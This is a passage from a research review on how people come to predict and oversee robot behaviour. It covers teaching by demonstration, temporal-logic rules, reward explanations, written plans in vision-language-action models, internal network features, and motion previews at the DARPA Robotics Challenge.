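Since w_step is −1, w_mud must be −2 or lower, a penalty at least as large as that for two steps. If the taxi would have taken the shorter path in a tie, w_mud must be lower than −2.

Suppose the taxi also drives through one mud square elsewhere to save four steps. A mud square is then at most as bad as four extra steps. Detours on a grid always add an even number of steps, so apart from ties the learner can now predict every choice between a detour and a single mud square. But if the choice is between two mud squares and six extra steps, it depends on whether a mud square is better or worse than three extra steps, and the learner can't tell which from the two demonstrations.

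The learner in this example already knew that steps cost 1. Without that knowledge, the first demonstration would also fit a taxi that earned a reward for driving as far as possible. The general rule is that k unknown weights require at least k independent constraints. With fewer, there is always some set of changes to the weights, v, for which

v·(μ(shown) − μ(alternative)) = 0

in every comparison the learner has made. Anyone could add any multiple of v to the weights, positive or negative, and the result would still fit everything the robot had done. Geometrically, the reward functions that fit would include a full line. Once there are k independent constraints, they form a cone that contains no full line, though the cone can still be wide. One demonstration can supply several constraints, because the learner can compare it with several alternatives, but a robot with 50 features still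 requires at least 50 comparisons.

To choose the next demonstration, a program keeps many guesses at the weights the learner may have in mind. After each demonstration, it treats a guess as less likely the further it is from fitting what the learner saw. It can then pick a situation in which the robot's path would surprise someone who held the most likely beliefs. Learners also take tests along the way and see the correct path when they get one wrong.

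Narayan reports that Lee and colleagues found people predicted a robot's actions better when the lessons gradually became harder, and that a follow-up study found feedback on tests helped. But Narayan also describes an apparent limit on how well people understand subtle policies, even after several such improvements.

### Wrong answers and explanations as teaching tools

Narayan tried to raise that limit with two techniques from school classrooms. Thirty-nine people recruited online learned to predict the paths of the taxi and a second robot, which could pick up a skateboard to reduce the penalty for each step. One group practised by predicting the robot's path, another also explained its reasoning, and a third saw a wrong path, explained the error and corrected it. The wrong paths reflected common misconceptions, such as the belief that mud carries a smaller penalty than two steps.

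The thesis's abstract overstates the results when it says they suggest that these techniques improve retention. The groups did not differ significantly in how many paths they predicted correctly, either straight after the lesson (p = 0.53) or 24 to 36 hours later (p = 0.87). They also did not differ significantly in how their scores changed between the tests (p = 0.59), or in how much reward their predicted paths would have lost compared with the best path. The two experimental groups improved slightly over time while the control group got slightly worse. But only 30 people took the second test, including 8 of the 13 who had explained their reasoning, so the trend could be due to who came back. Narayan estimates that a proper test would need 20 to 40 people per group.

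Straight after the lesson, people predicted significantly more of the taxi's paths correctly than of the skateboarding robot's (p = 0.015), and their mistakes with the taxi were less severe (p < 0.001). The difference in severity was still significant at the second test (p = 0.007). Narayan attributes the gap to closer trade-offs in the skateboard task, where a small error about the weights can change the best path even on a board of only 30 squares.

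Narayan also sorted people's written explanations by type. Of the 25 people who gave them, 15 reasoned mostly about costs and rewards, and those 15 generally predicted better than the rest. This supports the assumption that people learn by inferring a reward function, although the other groups had at most four members each. The experiment disguised the mud as yellow squares, so participants had no everyday beliefs to overcome, whereas a person watching a robot handle laundry already has many beliefs about how laundry should be done.

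These lessons would be harder to write for a robot such as Isaac 0, because its vision-language-action model has no short list of weights for features that a person can see. An engineer could estimate such a list from the robot's behaviour, but weights for speed, neatness and distance would not explain why a policy stops working when somebody turns a bottle another 20 degrees.

### Searching for situations that produce a behaviour

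*RoCUS* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2020) presents a program that searches a simulator for situations in which a robot shows a behaviour the user has specified, such as jerky movement or passing close to obstacles. The robot does not have to follow a known reward function. The program also takes into account how likely each situation is. A self-driving car may swerve most sharply when it meets a farm animal at 60 miles per hour, but somebody who will only use it in New York City has more reason to know how it reacts to pedestrians.

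For a robot that always behaves the same way in the same situation, the rule is

P(situation | behaviour) ∝ P(situation) × match

where the match is higher the closer the robot's behaviour comes to the target. Suppose two tangled shirts turn up once in 1,000 folds and make a laundry robot jerk violently, for a match of 1. An inside-out sleeve turns up once in 20 folds and makes it jerk slightly, for a match of 0.1. The products are 0.001 and 0.005, so the program would choose five inside-out sleeves for every pair of tangled shirts.

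The program repeatedly makes a random change to a situation, simulates what the robot would do, and keeps or discards the change based on whether this product rises or falls. It varies the surroundings rather than the joints, so extra joints do not enlarge the search, although they may slow each simulation. Zhou and colleagues used the method to examine controllers for a robot crossing a flat arena and for a seven-joint arm reaching for targets. They found a controller with poorly chosen settings and improved it.

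Engineers can therefore learn something about high-dimensional robots from this kind of search. A supervisor might benefit from watching the same examples, but that depends on whether people generalise from them correctly. It also depends on the simulator, because the program cannot find the tangles that matter if the simulator does not reproduce how cloth tangles.

### Contrasting examples with a seven-joint arm

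In *Varying How We Teach*, Horter, Glassman and colleagues tested people's predictions of the Franka Panda, an arm with seven joints. Their method comes from variation theory, an account of classroom learning in which people need to see what a concept excludes as well as what it includes. Participants had to learn to recognise an unnatural style of movement, in which the arm turned one joint at a time, starting at the wrist. In each test situation, they chose between videos of this movement, a movement that started at the shoulder, and a movement that looked natural.

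People who had received no teaching were right only 2% of the time, far below the 33% expected from guessing. About 90% of their answers were the natural movement, so their existing idea of how an arm moves misled them.

A second group watched 14 videos of the correct movement and reached 52.4%. A third group watched 14 videos in pairs that showed the wrist-first and shoulder-first movements side by side, with the correct one marked, and reached 70.2%. The difference between these two groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). In situations with a new starting or end position, the second group scored 50.0% and the third 72.4% (p = 0.01). That result is promising, but the test was one-sided and seems to have counted each of the 40 people twice, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

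The test also favoured the third group. Someone who had learned only that the robot did not move naturally, and guessed between the other two videos, would be right 50% of the time, which is exactly what the second group scored in new situations. The third group had practised telling those two movements apart, and might do less well with a wrong movement they had never seen, such as one caused by a failing motor.

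Examples can therefore improve people's predictions of a high-dimensional robot, at least when they are recognising how a seven-joint arm will reach for something. Dragan and Srinivasa showed this for familiar situations, and Horter and colleagues found tentative evidence for it in new ones. In both cases, the researchers chose the examples. The user studies of critical states and reward lessons used video games, grid worlds and a simulated car that could only steer. None of these experiments tested whether people could predict a humanoid's whole-body movement.

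### What people learn on the job

Most supervisors will learn a robot's behaviour mainly by working with it. In *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction*, Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues (2023) point out that repeatedly watching a robot at work reveals only parts of what it has learned.

People who train a robot by choosing between pairs of movements may get a more informative view of what it has learned. Habibian and colleagues give the example of a chair-assembling robot that shows a person two movements, which both reach for a chair leg but then carry it to different places. The person can infer that the robot has learned to grasp the leg but not where to put it. Weave's specialists get a different view because they are called in when the robot gets stuck.

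*Dynamics of Mental Models* (Gebellí, Garell and colleagues, 2025) followed 31 nurses and nursing assistants at a rehabilitation unit for five weeks. A wheeled robot patrolled patients' rooms and alerted staff by phone if it found somebody on the floor, a patient standing alone or a door that should have been open. It entered rooms 7,656 times. The researchers asked staff what the robot would do in certain situations, how it worked and how sure they were of their answers. They scored correctness and confidence from 0 to 1. Each question had five possible answers, so guessing would score about 0.2 for correctness.

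| | Before the tutorial | After the tutorial | Correlation with hours of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt understanding, information available | 0.14 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| Measured understanding, information available | 0.13 | 0.42 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Felt understanding, no information available | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| Measured understanding, no information available | 0.24 | 0.30 (not a significant rise) | −0.40 |

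"Information available" means staff could have learned the answer from the tutorial, working with the robot or an explanation they had asked for. The tutorial improved their knowledge of the features it covered, but a few minutes later they still got fewer than half of the questions about them right. It also made them feel they understood features it had not covered.

Staff who had used the robot's phone app for longer were more confident but did not have significantly better knowledge. They were wrong more often about how the robot detected closed doors and standing people, which staff had no way to learn. Knowing how this detection works helps to predict the robot's mistakes. For example, the robot assumed that a door was closed when it could not find a path into the room, so a trolley in the doorway might plausibly have set off the closed-door alarm.

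The correlations come from 67 questionnaires, many of them from the same people at different times, so they are less certain than if 67 different people had answered. But they agree with an earlier video experiment, in which Ososky, Jentsch and Phillips (2013, *Human Considerations In The Application Of Cognitive Decision Models For Hri*) asked people what a robot was doing and what it would probably do next. With more exposure, participants felt they knew the robot better, but their accounts of its behaviour continued to diverge.

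People's initial beliefs about a robot can make experience with it more or less useful. Someone who knows that a robot is a security guard will interpret its movements more accurately than someone who doesn't know its purpose. But an observer who mistakes it for a groundskeeper may misread those movements and feel sure they are right. Even an observation that should correct the mistake can seem to confirm it. For instance, if the robot stops at a fence, the observer may assume it is inspecting the grass.

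### How experienced supervisors intervene

In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) compared supervisors ("operators" in the title) with different amounts of experience. Each of the 27 participants watched a simulated tracked robot explore four tunnels and could intervene once per tunnel by giving it a new destination. The researchers designed every run so that the robot would eventually get stuck or choose a poor route.

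The 11 novices intervened significantly earlier than the 11 people with intermediate experience and the 5 experts. Novices tended to react when the robot stalled or came close to a wall, while more experienced people gave it time to recover. A failure was always coming, so intervening early could still have been a good prediction. But after the novices intervened, the robot did not explore significantly more of the tunnel than it did on its own (p = 0.13), whereas it did with help from the other two groups.

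Confidence did not follow the same order. Novices rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10, experts at 6.8 and the intermediate group at 4.2, although only 19 people answered this question. A company that let staff work unsupervised once they felt confident would therefore have approved the novices before the intermediate group, even though the intermediate group did better.

In one tunnel, the robot did better alone than with human help. It made its only serious mistake near the end, when it went back down a long tunnel it had already explored instead of entering a shorter new one. Few people noticed this error, which was harder to spot than a stalled robot because a supervisor had to keep track of where the robot had been and know where it should go next.

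The study does not establish that practice made the experts better. It included only five experts, who may have differed from the novices in other ways, including their general knowledge of robotics. The statistical tests also appear to treat each person's four runs as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are. A tracked vehicle moves much more simply than an arm or a humanoid, so the experts' skill at judging when it will free itself may not carry over to those robots.

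### Using a model of how people learn

Tian and Tomizuka propose that a robot could speed up this learning by taking it into account. They assume that a person's beliefs about the robot change after each observation according to a rule, just as the robot's state changes according to its dynamics. The engineer estimates this rule from how people's behaviour changes with practice, and the robot then plans movements that bring their beliefs closer to the truth. The full problem is intractable, so the method allows only fairly simple beliefs. In an in-person test with a seven-joint arm, the method helped people get better at controlling the arm.

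Those people were operators, who can see how the arm responds to each command. When a supervisor intervenes, they often get no such feedback, because the intervention prevents the predicted event. A novice who stops a robot every time it hesitates will never find out how often it would have recovered. In the tunnel experiment, the run ended as soon as a participant intervened, and only the researchers later compared the result with what the robot would have done alone. A training program could show supervisors that comparison. For a robot that handles cloth or works close to people, this would require a simulator accurate enough to predict what the robot would have done.

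## Explaining a policy through rules, stated reasons and network features

Watching a robot is a slow way to learn how it behaves, so researchers have also tried to explain policies directly. They have written a policy's limits as logical rules, described its reward function, built robots that describe their next step in words, and searched neural networks for internal signals that a person can recognise. A supervisor needs these explanations to improve their predictions in situations they haven't seen.

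Asking users whether they like an explanation does not show whether it helps them predict what a system will do. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (Sado, Loo and colleagues, 2021) describes a study in which Hase and Bansal examined how explanations affected people's ability to predict an AI system's behavior. The explanations that people considered good were not the same as the ones that helped.

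An explanation can be faithful, meaning that it describes what really drives the robot, without helping a supervisor predict what the robot will do. A printout of every number in a neural network would be completely faithful, but no supervisor could predict anything from it. An unfaithful explanation can also be useful for a while. Suppose a laundry robot always picks up the brightest shirt, which is usually the nearest one because of where the lamp stands. A supervisor who believes that it picks the nearest shirt will predict well until somebody moves the lamp. Testing supervisors only in familiar situations would not reveal the problem.

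### Rules in temporal logic

Signal temporal logic, or STL, is a formal language for rules about quantities that change over time. Let p be the distance in centimetres from a robot's gripper to the nearest person, and s the distance from the gripper to a shelf. An engineer might write

G[0,30](p > 20) ∧ F[0,30](s < 5)

G means "at every moment in the interval", F means "at some moment in the interval", and ∧ means "and". For the next 30 seconds, the gripper must stay more than 20 centimetres from everybody, and at some point it must come within 5 centimetres of the shelf.

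This formula faithfully describes the robot's limits if a controller enforces it, but it may not hold in new situations if a program inferred it from examples of the robot's behaviour. Either way, each symbol has an exact meaning, which is why many researchers call such formulas interpretable.

A formula permits many different movements. The one above doesn't mention the elbow, so the robot could obey it and still hit somebody with its elbow. To decide whether a formula is good enough, a person has to consider every movement it allows and reject the formula if any of them is harmful.

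*STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested whether people could judge rules for a simulated team playing capture the flag on a grid. Each of the 62 participants judged 30 cases, choosing one of three answers: the rule was valid, meaning every plan that obeyed it won the game; it allowed a losing plan; or it was impossible to obey.

Participants were right 45% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, compared with 33% for random guessing. They were biased towards approving rules. They were right more often than wrong on valid rules, but the reverse was true for rules that allowed a losing plan. Half of the rules were valid, so someone who approved every rule without reading it would have been right about 50% of the time, more often than the participants were.

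People were slightly more confident when they were right, but the difference was too small to make confidence a useful guide to correctness (an effect size of 0.09). The 13 participants who knew formal methods, the branch of engineering that uses such logics, were just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Greater familiarity correlated only weakly with higher scores (0.28).

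Siu and colleagues also presented rules in indented English and as decision trees. People preferred the English, but the format made no significant difference to accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols do not explain the poor results. The researchers suspect that many participants looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it.

They also reviewed 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that described temporal logic as interpretable. Three cited relevant social-science research, and none tested the claim on people other than its own authors.

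### Whether checking one's work helps

In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) then tried a method from education, asking some participants to draw example paths before they judged a rule. The simulated robot had to reach a target within 30 steps without coming within one square of a stationary opponent. Participants in two of the three groups had to draw three winning paths that obeyed the rule to call it valid, or one losing path that obeyed it to call it invalid. In one of these two groups, software rejected any path that broke the rule. Fifty-five people completed the study, and the researchers excluded eight who had given up on the task.

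| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Judged the rules only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drew paths, no feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drew paths, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

Overall accuracy was 65%, with a standard deviation of 15 points. This is not clearly better than the earlier 45%, because people now chose between only two answers and could get half right by guessing. The three groups did not differ significantly in accuracy or confidence. Drawing paths nearly doubled the time people spent, but there is no good evidence that it helped.

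Three winning paths are weak evidence about the rest, because a robot that can move in four directions or stay put has 5³⁰, or about 10²¹, possible sequences of 30 moves. When a rule was invalid, people who got the answer wrong were more likely to have drawn paths that obeyed it. They had understood the rule well enough to follow it but missed the losing paths it also allowed. In the group without feedback, 34% of the paths broke the rule, so some people may have rejected an invalid rule because of a path it did not allow.

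One participant had a better strategy, which was to imagine that the robot was trying to lose and look for any way it could. Hurley and colleagues suggest training people to search for such cases, or having software find them. STL makes the software option feasible because it can measure how narrowly a movement obeys a rule. For the gripper rule, the margin is

min{ smallest value of (p − 20), largest value of (5 − s) }

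If the gripper comes no closer than 23 centimetres to anyone and gets within 1 centimetre of the shelf, the two values are 3 and 4, so the margin is 3. A program could show people the movements with the smallest margins. But it might never show them the elbow collision, because the gripper's margin can be large even when the elbow hits someone.

Supervisors usually need to predict only the robot's next movement, which may be easier than judging every movement a rule allows. Hurley and colleagues acknowledge that their task requires an unusually complete understanding. A simple rule might still be useful as a boundary. A supervisor who knows that the whole arm will stay over the table doesn't have to worry about the other side of the room. Neither study tested rules as boundaries, and both used grid worlds.

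### How people misread the logic

*Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) examined the errors people make with linear temporal logic (LTL), which uses similar operators but counts steps instead of measuring time. Two members of the team had attended a talk in which a roboticist made a mistake while introducing LTL, and neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. Over two years, the team surveyed three classes of students (90, 57 and 11 people) and 29 researchers who had used LTL before. The researchers made errors similar to the students'.

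People misunderstood "finally" and "until". They also overlooked "finally" and "globally" where these appeared in a formula, or added them where they didn't. Leaving one out can change a rule completely. Suppose an engineer wants a gripper to open whenever it touches a hand, and writes

touch → X(open)

where X means "in the next step". This rule applies only at the first moment. If the gripper touches a hand ten seconds later, the rule does not require it to open. The engineer should have written G(touch → X(open)). Similarly, "the arm waits until the door opens" suggests in ordinary English that the arm then moves, but the corresponding formula would allow it to keep waiting.

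Translating English into LTL caused the most errors. People translate in this direction when they write rules, so a robot may obey a rule that its author never intended. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) presents a method that avoids this step. A person only labels example sequences and answers questions in ordinary language, and a program infers the formula. This should help people who write rules, but a supervisor would still have to work out what the finished rule allows.

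### Explaining the reward function

An explanation of the reward function describes the trade-offs the robot makes, such as between speed and neatness. Lee, Admoni and Simmons doubted that a list of reward values would be enough, but for a long time there was little evidence on which form of explanation works best. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) found no study that had compared a broad set of techniques in several settings, and no comprehensive measure of whether people understood a reward function.

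Lindsay Sanneman and Julie Shah of MIT compared ways of explaining a robot's reward function in *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022). As the number of features in the reward function grew, people understood it less and reported a higher workload. Giving them the reward information directly was effective at every level of complexity, but they reported a higher workload when the information was complete or nearly complete. Abstraction, which combines related features into groups, was the next most effective method. In the most complex settings, it was also associated with a lower workload and better ratings from users. Direct information therefore seems best when there are few features or the person has time to study them, while a busy supervisor of a complex robot may do better with a good summary.

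In her thesis, *Transparent Value Alignment*, Sanneman (2023) also varied how many tasks people did at once and how many agents carried them out. The results again suggested a trade-off between giving people complete information and limiting their workload, and showed that the right abstraction depends on the task and the user. Sanneman suggests that simple, separate plans for many agents may be easier to interpret than complicated plans for a few. People gave better ratings to scenarios with more agents, but these ratings were opinions and did not test whether people could predict what the agents would do.

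The thesis also found that understanding a reward function has two components: knowing which features matter and how much, and knowing what behaviour follows from them. A supervisor needs to predict the behaviour correctly. This distinction may reconcile the success of direct information with the doubts of Lee and colleagues, because a person can know that mud is worse than an extra step and still add up the penalties for two routes incorrectly.

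### Choosing what to leave out

Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2024), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, proposed a way to generate abstractions automatically. A program looks for the explanation Z that maximises

I(Y; Z) − βI(X; Z)

where X is the original features and Y is the reward. I(Y; Z) is how much the explanation reveals about the reward, I(X; Z) is how much detail about the features it includes, and β sets the penalty for detail. Both quantities are in bits.

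For example, suppose four equally common squares on a floor have rewards of 1, 0.8, −0.8 and −1. Listing all four takes 2 bits. Grouping the two good squares and the two bad ones takes 1 bit, and a person who assumed the average for each group would have a mean squared error of only 0.01. Grouping 1 with −0.8 and 0.8 with −1 also takes 1 bit, but the error is 0.81, hardly better than the 0.82 from assuming the average of all four squares. Two equally short summaries can therefore differ greatly in how useful they are.

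In the first experiment, 51 people saw explanations of the rewards on a 5-by-5 grid in the form of heat maps, and the analysis covered 45 of them. They ranked features by importance and drew the best path they could find. The researchers scored each path as

1 − (best possible reward − reward of the person's path) / (best possible reward − worst possible reward)

If the best path earned 4, the worst earned −6 and the person's path earned 2, the score would be 0.8. When rewards were scattered at random, explanations with larger errors led to worse rankings (a correlation of −0.83) and worse paths (−0.68). The pattern was similar when rewards changed smoothly across the grid. More detailed explanations correlated with a higher workload on the random grid (0.53), but the correlation on the smooth grid was not significant (0.23, p = 0.13).

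A second experiment gave rewards to colours, and people drew paths through a grid of coloured samples. Explanations with smaller errors again led to better rankings, though the correlations were weaker (−0.47 and −0.40), but this time they did not lead to significantly better paths. Sanneman and colleagues attribute this to the more complicated pictures in the colour explanations. But the layouts also differed. On the first grid, the explanation was a map of the same squares that people then had to cross, while the colour task required them to apply what they had learned to a different layout, which is closer to what a supervisor has to do in a new situation.

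### Explaining single decisions

Other methods explain one decision at a time. Reward decomposition splits the total reward that a robot expects from an action into parts:

Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + …

A laundry robot might estimate that folding a shirt at once will earn 4 points for speed and 3 for neatness, while smoothing it first will earn 2 for speed and 6 for neatness. A bar chart of these numbers would show that the robot smooths the shirt first because the gain in neatness outweighs the delay. A saliency map instead highlights the parts of an image that influenced the decision.

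Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, compared these methods in an experiment with 124 people and a simple strategy game. People's mental models clearly improved only when they had both the bars and the saliency maps. The two methods may not be equally faithful. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) points out that reward decomposition is part of the agent's decision-making from training onwards, whereas saliency maps are generated afterwards and may not reflect how the agent decides.

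*Experiential Explanations For Reinforcement Learning* comes closer to testing prediction directly. Its method trains extra models alongside the policy to learn how different sources of reward affect the agent in different states, then uses them to explain why the agent didn't do something else. In two studies, people who received these explanations predicted the agent's actions better than people who received standard explanations.

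*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) reports an experiment in which people taught a physical robot by guiding it through tasks by hand. Some received an explanation naming the feature of the reward function the robot was most uncertain about. They concentrated on that feature, and the robot learned a better reward function from their demonstrations. People who had to work out the uncertain feature from the robot's movements often chose the wrong one. With the explanation, however, demonstrations also became more variable on the features it did not name, which suggests that people paid less attention to them.

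These people were teaching the robot rather than predicting its movements, but supervisors could react the same way. An explanation that draws a specialist's attention to a sleeve may distract them from someone's hand. Reward explanations, like lessons about rewards, are also of little use when a vision-language-action model has no short list of weights to explain.

### Plans that a robot writes before it moves

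Some vision-language-action models generate text before they generate movement. Given a camera image and an instruction to fold a shirt, such a model might write that it will grasp the left sleeve and that its hand should move down and to the left. It then produces the motor commands. For a fixed instruction, the calculation is

P(text, action | image) = P(text | image) × P(action | text, image)

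A written plan could be very useful to a supervisor because it gives the robot's immediate goal before the arm moves. But the plan might not be faithful, because the action depends on the image as well as the text. If text and movement always agree in the training examples, the network can learn to produce both from the image and make little use of the text when it chooses a movement. The plan and the movement would then match in ordinary situations but could differ in unusual ones.

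To find out whether the text affects the movement, a researcher has to change the text while keeping the image the same. If the plan now mentions the collar instead of the sleeve, the hand should go to the collar. Some models ignored a changed instruction in tests by Fei and colleagues, which is a reason for caution. Those tests changed a user's instruction rather than a plan the model had written, but a policy that makes little use of instructions might also make little use of its own plans.

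A plan that has no effect on the robot's movement could still help a supervisor if it usually matches what the robot does, but the match matters most when something goes wrong. Suppose a robot succeeds in 96 of 100 attempts, and follows its written plan in all 96 successes but in only one of the four failures. The plan would be right 97% of the time overall, but only 25% of the time when the supervisor was most needed. Researchers should therefore report agreement between plan and movement separately for failed attempts.

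Written plans also leave out most of the movement. "Grasp the left sleeve" does not show where the elbow will go, but a preview of the motion could. At four words per second, a 20-word plan also takes five seconds to read, about as long as one of the shorter corrections by Weave's specialists.

### Features inside the network

Researchers can also look inside the policy. As a neural network processes an image, it produces long lists of intermediate numbers called activations. A feature is a pattern in these numbers that corresponds to something recognisable, such as moving quickly or raising the hand. In one common approach, the pattern is a direction v of length 1, and its strength in a list of activations h is v·h. Researchers can find such a direction by comparing activations recorded while the robot moves quickly with others recorded while it moves slowly. They then change the activations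 to

h′ = h + αv

and see whether the robot behaves differently. For instance, if h is (3, 1) and v is (0.6, 0.8), the strength is 2.6. Setting α to 2 changes h to (4.2, 2.6) and raises the strength to 4.6. If the arm speeds up as a result, the feature has a causal effect on speed, which is evidence that describing the policy in terms of this feature is at least partly faithful. The change may affect other behaviour as well, so researchers also have to check what else it does.

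This kind of experiment shows that an engineer can control the robot through the feature, but not that a supervisor can predict the robot better by reading the feature. A reading of the arm's speed might only repeat what the supervisor can already see. A reading of the robot's next goal would be more useful, but only if it changed early enough and the supervisor knew how reliable it was. Researchers do not appear to have tested whether people predict a vision-language-action model's movements better when they can see its internal features.

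Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation*, instead explained individual neurons in much smaller networks. They recorded the robot's state and each neuron's response, then trained a decision tree to predict each neuron's response from the state. A path through the tree lists the conditions, such as an angle below one value and a speed below another, under which the neuron responds in a certain way. Another program learned to infer these conditions from the neuron's response, so that the explanation would still work when nobody could measure the robot's full state. Ideally, each neuron would represent one strategy, such as recovering from a slip.

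Wang and colleagues measured interpretability with three formulas. One was the mutual information gap, which is large when a single neuron carries much more information about a strategy than any other neuron. In simple control tasks such as balancing a pendulum, better scores on this measure correlated with shorter and simpler explanations (0.43 to 0.51). The other two measures barely correlated with either (−0.15 to 0.16). A network can therefore score well on an interpretability measure without having explanations that are easier to read, let alone ones that improve a supervisor's predictions.

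The explanations were also more complicated for more complicated tasks. For four types of network, the average number of "cognitive chunks", a measure of how much a reader has to keep in mind, was between 1.7 and 1.9 in the simple control tasks and about 4 in a locomotion task. These policies were tiny compared with a vision-language-action model. The decision trees came from recorded behaviour, so they could be wrong in situations the recordings did not include.

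A user study of internal features would need to include such situations. Two groups of supervisors could watch the same recordings of a robot, each stopped before the robot failed or succeeded, and predict what happened next. One group would also see the reading of a real feature, and the other would see an equally convincing display of only the arm's current speed. If both groups did equally well, the feature would have added nothing to what supervisors could learn by watching the arm.

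## Displays and controls that reduce what a person must work out

A supervisor who is given an explanation of a robot's policy must still work out what the robot's body will do. A display can instead show the planned movement before it happens, so the supervisor only has to look. Engineers have also simplified the controls so that an operator can move an arm without commanding each joint. Both methods have helped people run robots with many joints, although simpler controls help supervisors much less than operators.

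### Playing a plan before the robot moves

Calvert (2026), in *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots*, describes how the robotics group at IHMC, a research institute in Florida, previews the movements of humanoids such as Alex, which has 29 degrees of freedom plus 6 in each hand. A planner works out the position of every joint throughout the movement. The software then calculates where those positions put the hands, elbows and feet, and plays the result on screen as a transparent figure. Footprints show where the robot will step. An arm can appear blue if the robot can reach the planned pose, and red if the pose is out of reach or nearly so. The operator checks the figure for collisions and awkward postures before letting the robot move.

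The person is an operator while choosing the movement and a supervisor while the robot carries it out. A preview is most useful in the second role because it shows how the robot will use its redundancy. Someone who has watched the robot's elbow pass over the edge of a table in the preview doesn't need to know how the planner divides movement among the joints. Extra joints add little work for the person, since the software calculates how they all move and the person still looks at one body.

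IHMC used an earlier version at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a competition run by the US Defense Department's research agency. In the 2015 final, each team had an hour to take a robot through eight tasks, including driving a car, opening a door, turning a valve and cutting a hole in a wall. To get the robot out of the car, IHMC's operators stepped through a fixed sequence of movements and could preview each one before the robot made it.

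The organisers limited communication with the robots to imitate a disaster site, which made a drawn figure more practical than video. A channel of about 9,600 bits a second stayed open throughout. If a robot has 30 joints and each angle takes 16 bits, one posture takes 480 bits, so the channel could carry 20 postures a second. An uncompressed colour image of only 64 by 64 pixels would take about ten seconds. Operators could therefore keep the figure's posture up to date even when the picture of the robot's surroundings was out of date.

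### What happened to the operators in 2015

Boston Engineering (2022) led a study of 20 teams at the final. Eighteen displayed a simulated figure of the robot, and 19 combined several kinds of sensor data in one view. Among teams with a lot of training, those that simulated movements before executing them were more than 2.5 times as successful at completing tasks as those that did not. Simulating first was the only interface technique that made a statistically significant difference. *Analysis of human–robot interaction at the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals* (Norton, Ober and colleagues, 2017) also links better performance to combined displays that let operators change their viewpoint.

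These results don't prove that previews caused the success. Each team chose its own tools, and a team that could build a good simulator may also have been better at other things. Among the teams with the best overall interaction technique, those that simulated first completed more tasks but also had more incidents. These teams may have attempted harder tasks or trusted the simulation too much.

Operators still made serious mistakes after months of practice. *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, by Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, collected the teams' own accounts and found that all of the top six teams had made major operator errors, which led to a fall, a reset or long delay, or a failed task. This finding counts teams with at least one major error, so it does not give an error rate per task, and it depends on what the teams were willing to report.

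The teams were also poor at predicting their overall scores. Their forecasts before the event were right 45% of the time, compared with 31% for random guesses. Boston Engineering predicted scores to within one point 71% of the time, using each team's interface, strategy and training. A score is much coarser than a movement, but most of the team members had built or programmed the robots themselves.

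Robots that had to balance fell much more often than robots on wheels, tracks or other stable bases. When moving around, they fell in 10.3% of attempts, compared with 2.4% for robots with stable bases. When handling objects, they fell in 6.7% of attempts, while robots with stable bases fell in none of their 63 attempts. Both differences were statistically significant, although the tests appear to treat repeated attempts by the same team as independent. A stable base may therefore help a supervisor more than a better display, because it nearly removes one kind of failure that the supervisor would otherwise have to foresee.

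### When the robot departs from its preview

A preview can be wrong about forces. IHMC's current Preview Mode moves a simulated figure through its positions without accurate physics or input from the robot's cameras, and it places objects where the author specified. Calvert reports two causes of falls when Alex was learning to walk through a door with a spring closer. Its balance controller was badly tuned for walking with the arms out. Also, when the robot shifted its weight to step, the arm holding the door shifted too, and the moving foot caught on the bottom of the door. These falls happened before IHMC added Preview Mode. A preview without forces could not have revealed the poor balance, and it would have shown the caught foot only if it modelled how the door moved with the arm.

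A preview can also show the robot's movements accurately but misrepresent its surroundings. At the 2015 final, one team's system misjudged the height of the ground by 4 centimetres, and its robot fell as it came off the rough terrain. On other occasions, a robot went through all the motions of grasping a valve but missed it, because the valve was beside its hand. The operator's display still showed an old scan of the surroundings, and the robot had lost track of its position within that scan.

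During a complete loss of contact, the figure on screen would keep moving according to the commands the operator had sent, whether or not the robot had carried them out. Some teams displayed two figures, one for the latest known posture and another for the posture when the last picture arrived. Boston Engineering recommends showing the robot's last known state alongside the commanded one. A team from Worcester Polytechnic Institute and Carnegie Mellon University put cameras at its robot's knees so that operators could compare each planned step with the step the robot had taken. Of the teams using Atlas, a two-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, it was the only one whose robot did not fall in the final. The team also worked slowly and used an automatic detector of balance errors, so this result can't be attributed to the cameras alone.

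Other people and objects can make a preview obsolete. In March 2026, somebody disturbed the robot Alex three times while it was opening a door. Alex tried again each time, succeeded on the fourth attempt, waited for the person to leave the doorway, and then lost its balance and fell while walking through. A preview of the normal sequence would have shown one attempt and no wait. IHMC also built a timeline of upcoming actions, but it cannot always show in advance how long each will take, because some last until the robot has reliably detected an object.

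Even an incomplete preview can remove some mistakes with little effort. IHMC mirrored a behaviour for a right-hand door, checked the general movements in simulation, and then tried it on its break room door. After less than two hours of adjustments on the real robot, Alex walked through in about 33 seconds.

### Drawing the plan in the room

A person watching a preview on a monitor has to match the picture to the room. Augmented reality avoids this by drawing the plan over the wearer's view of the real robot. *Communicating Robot Arm Motion Intent Through Mixed Reality Head-mounted Displays* (Rosen, Whitney and colleagues, 2017) tested how much this helps, using Baxter, a robot with seven joints in each arm.

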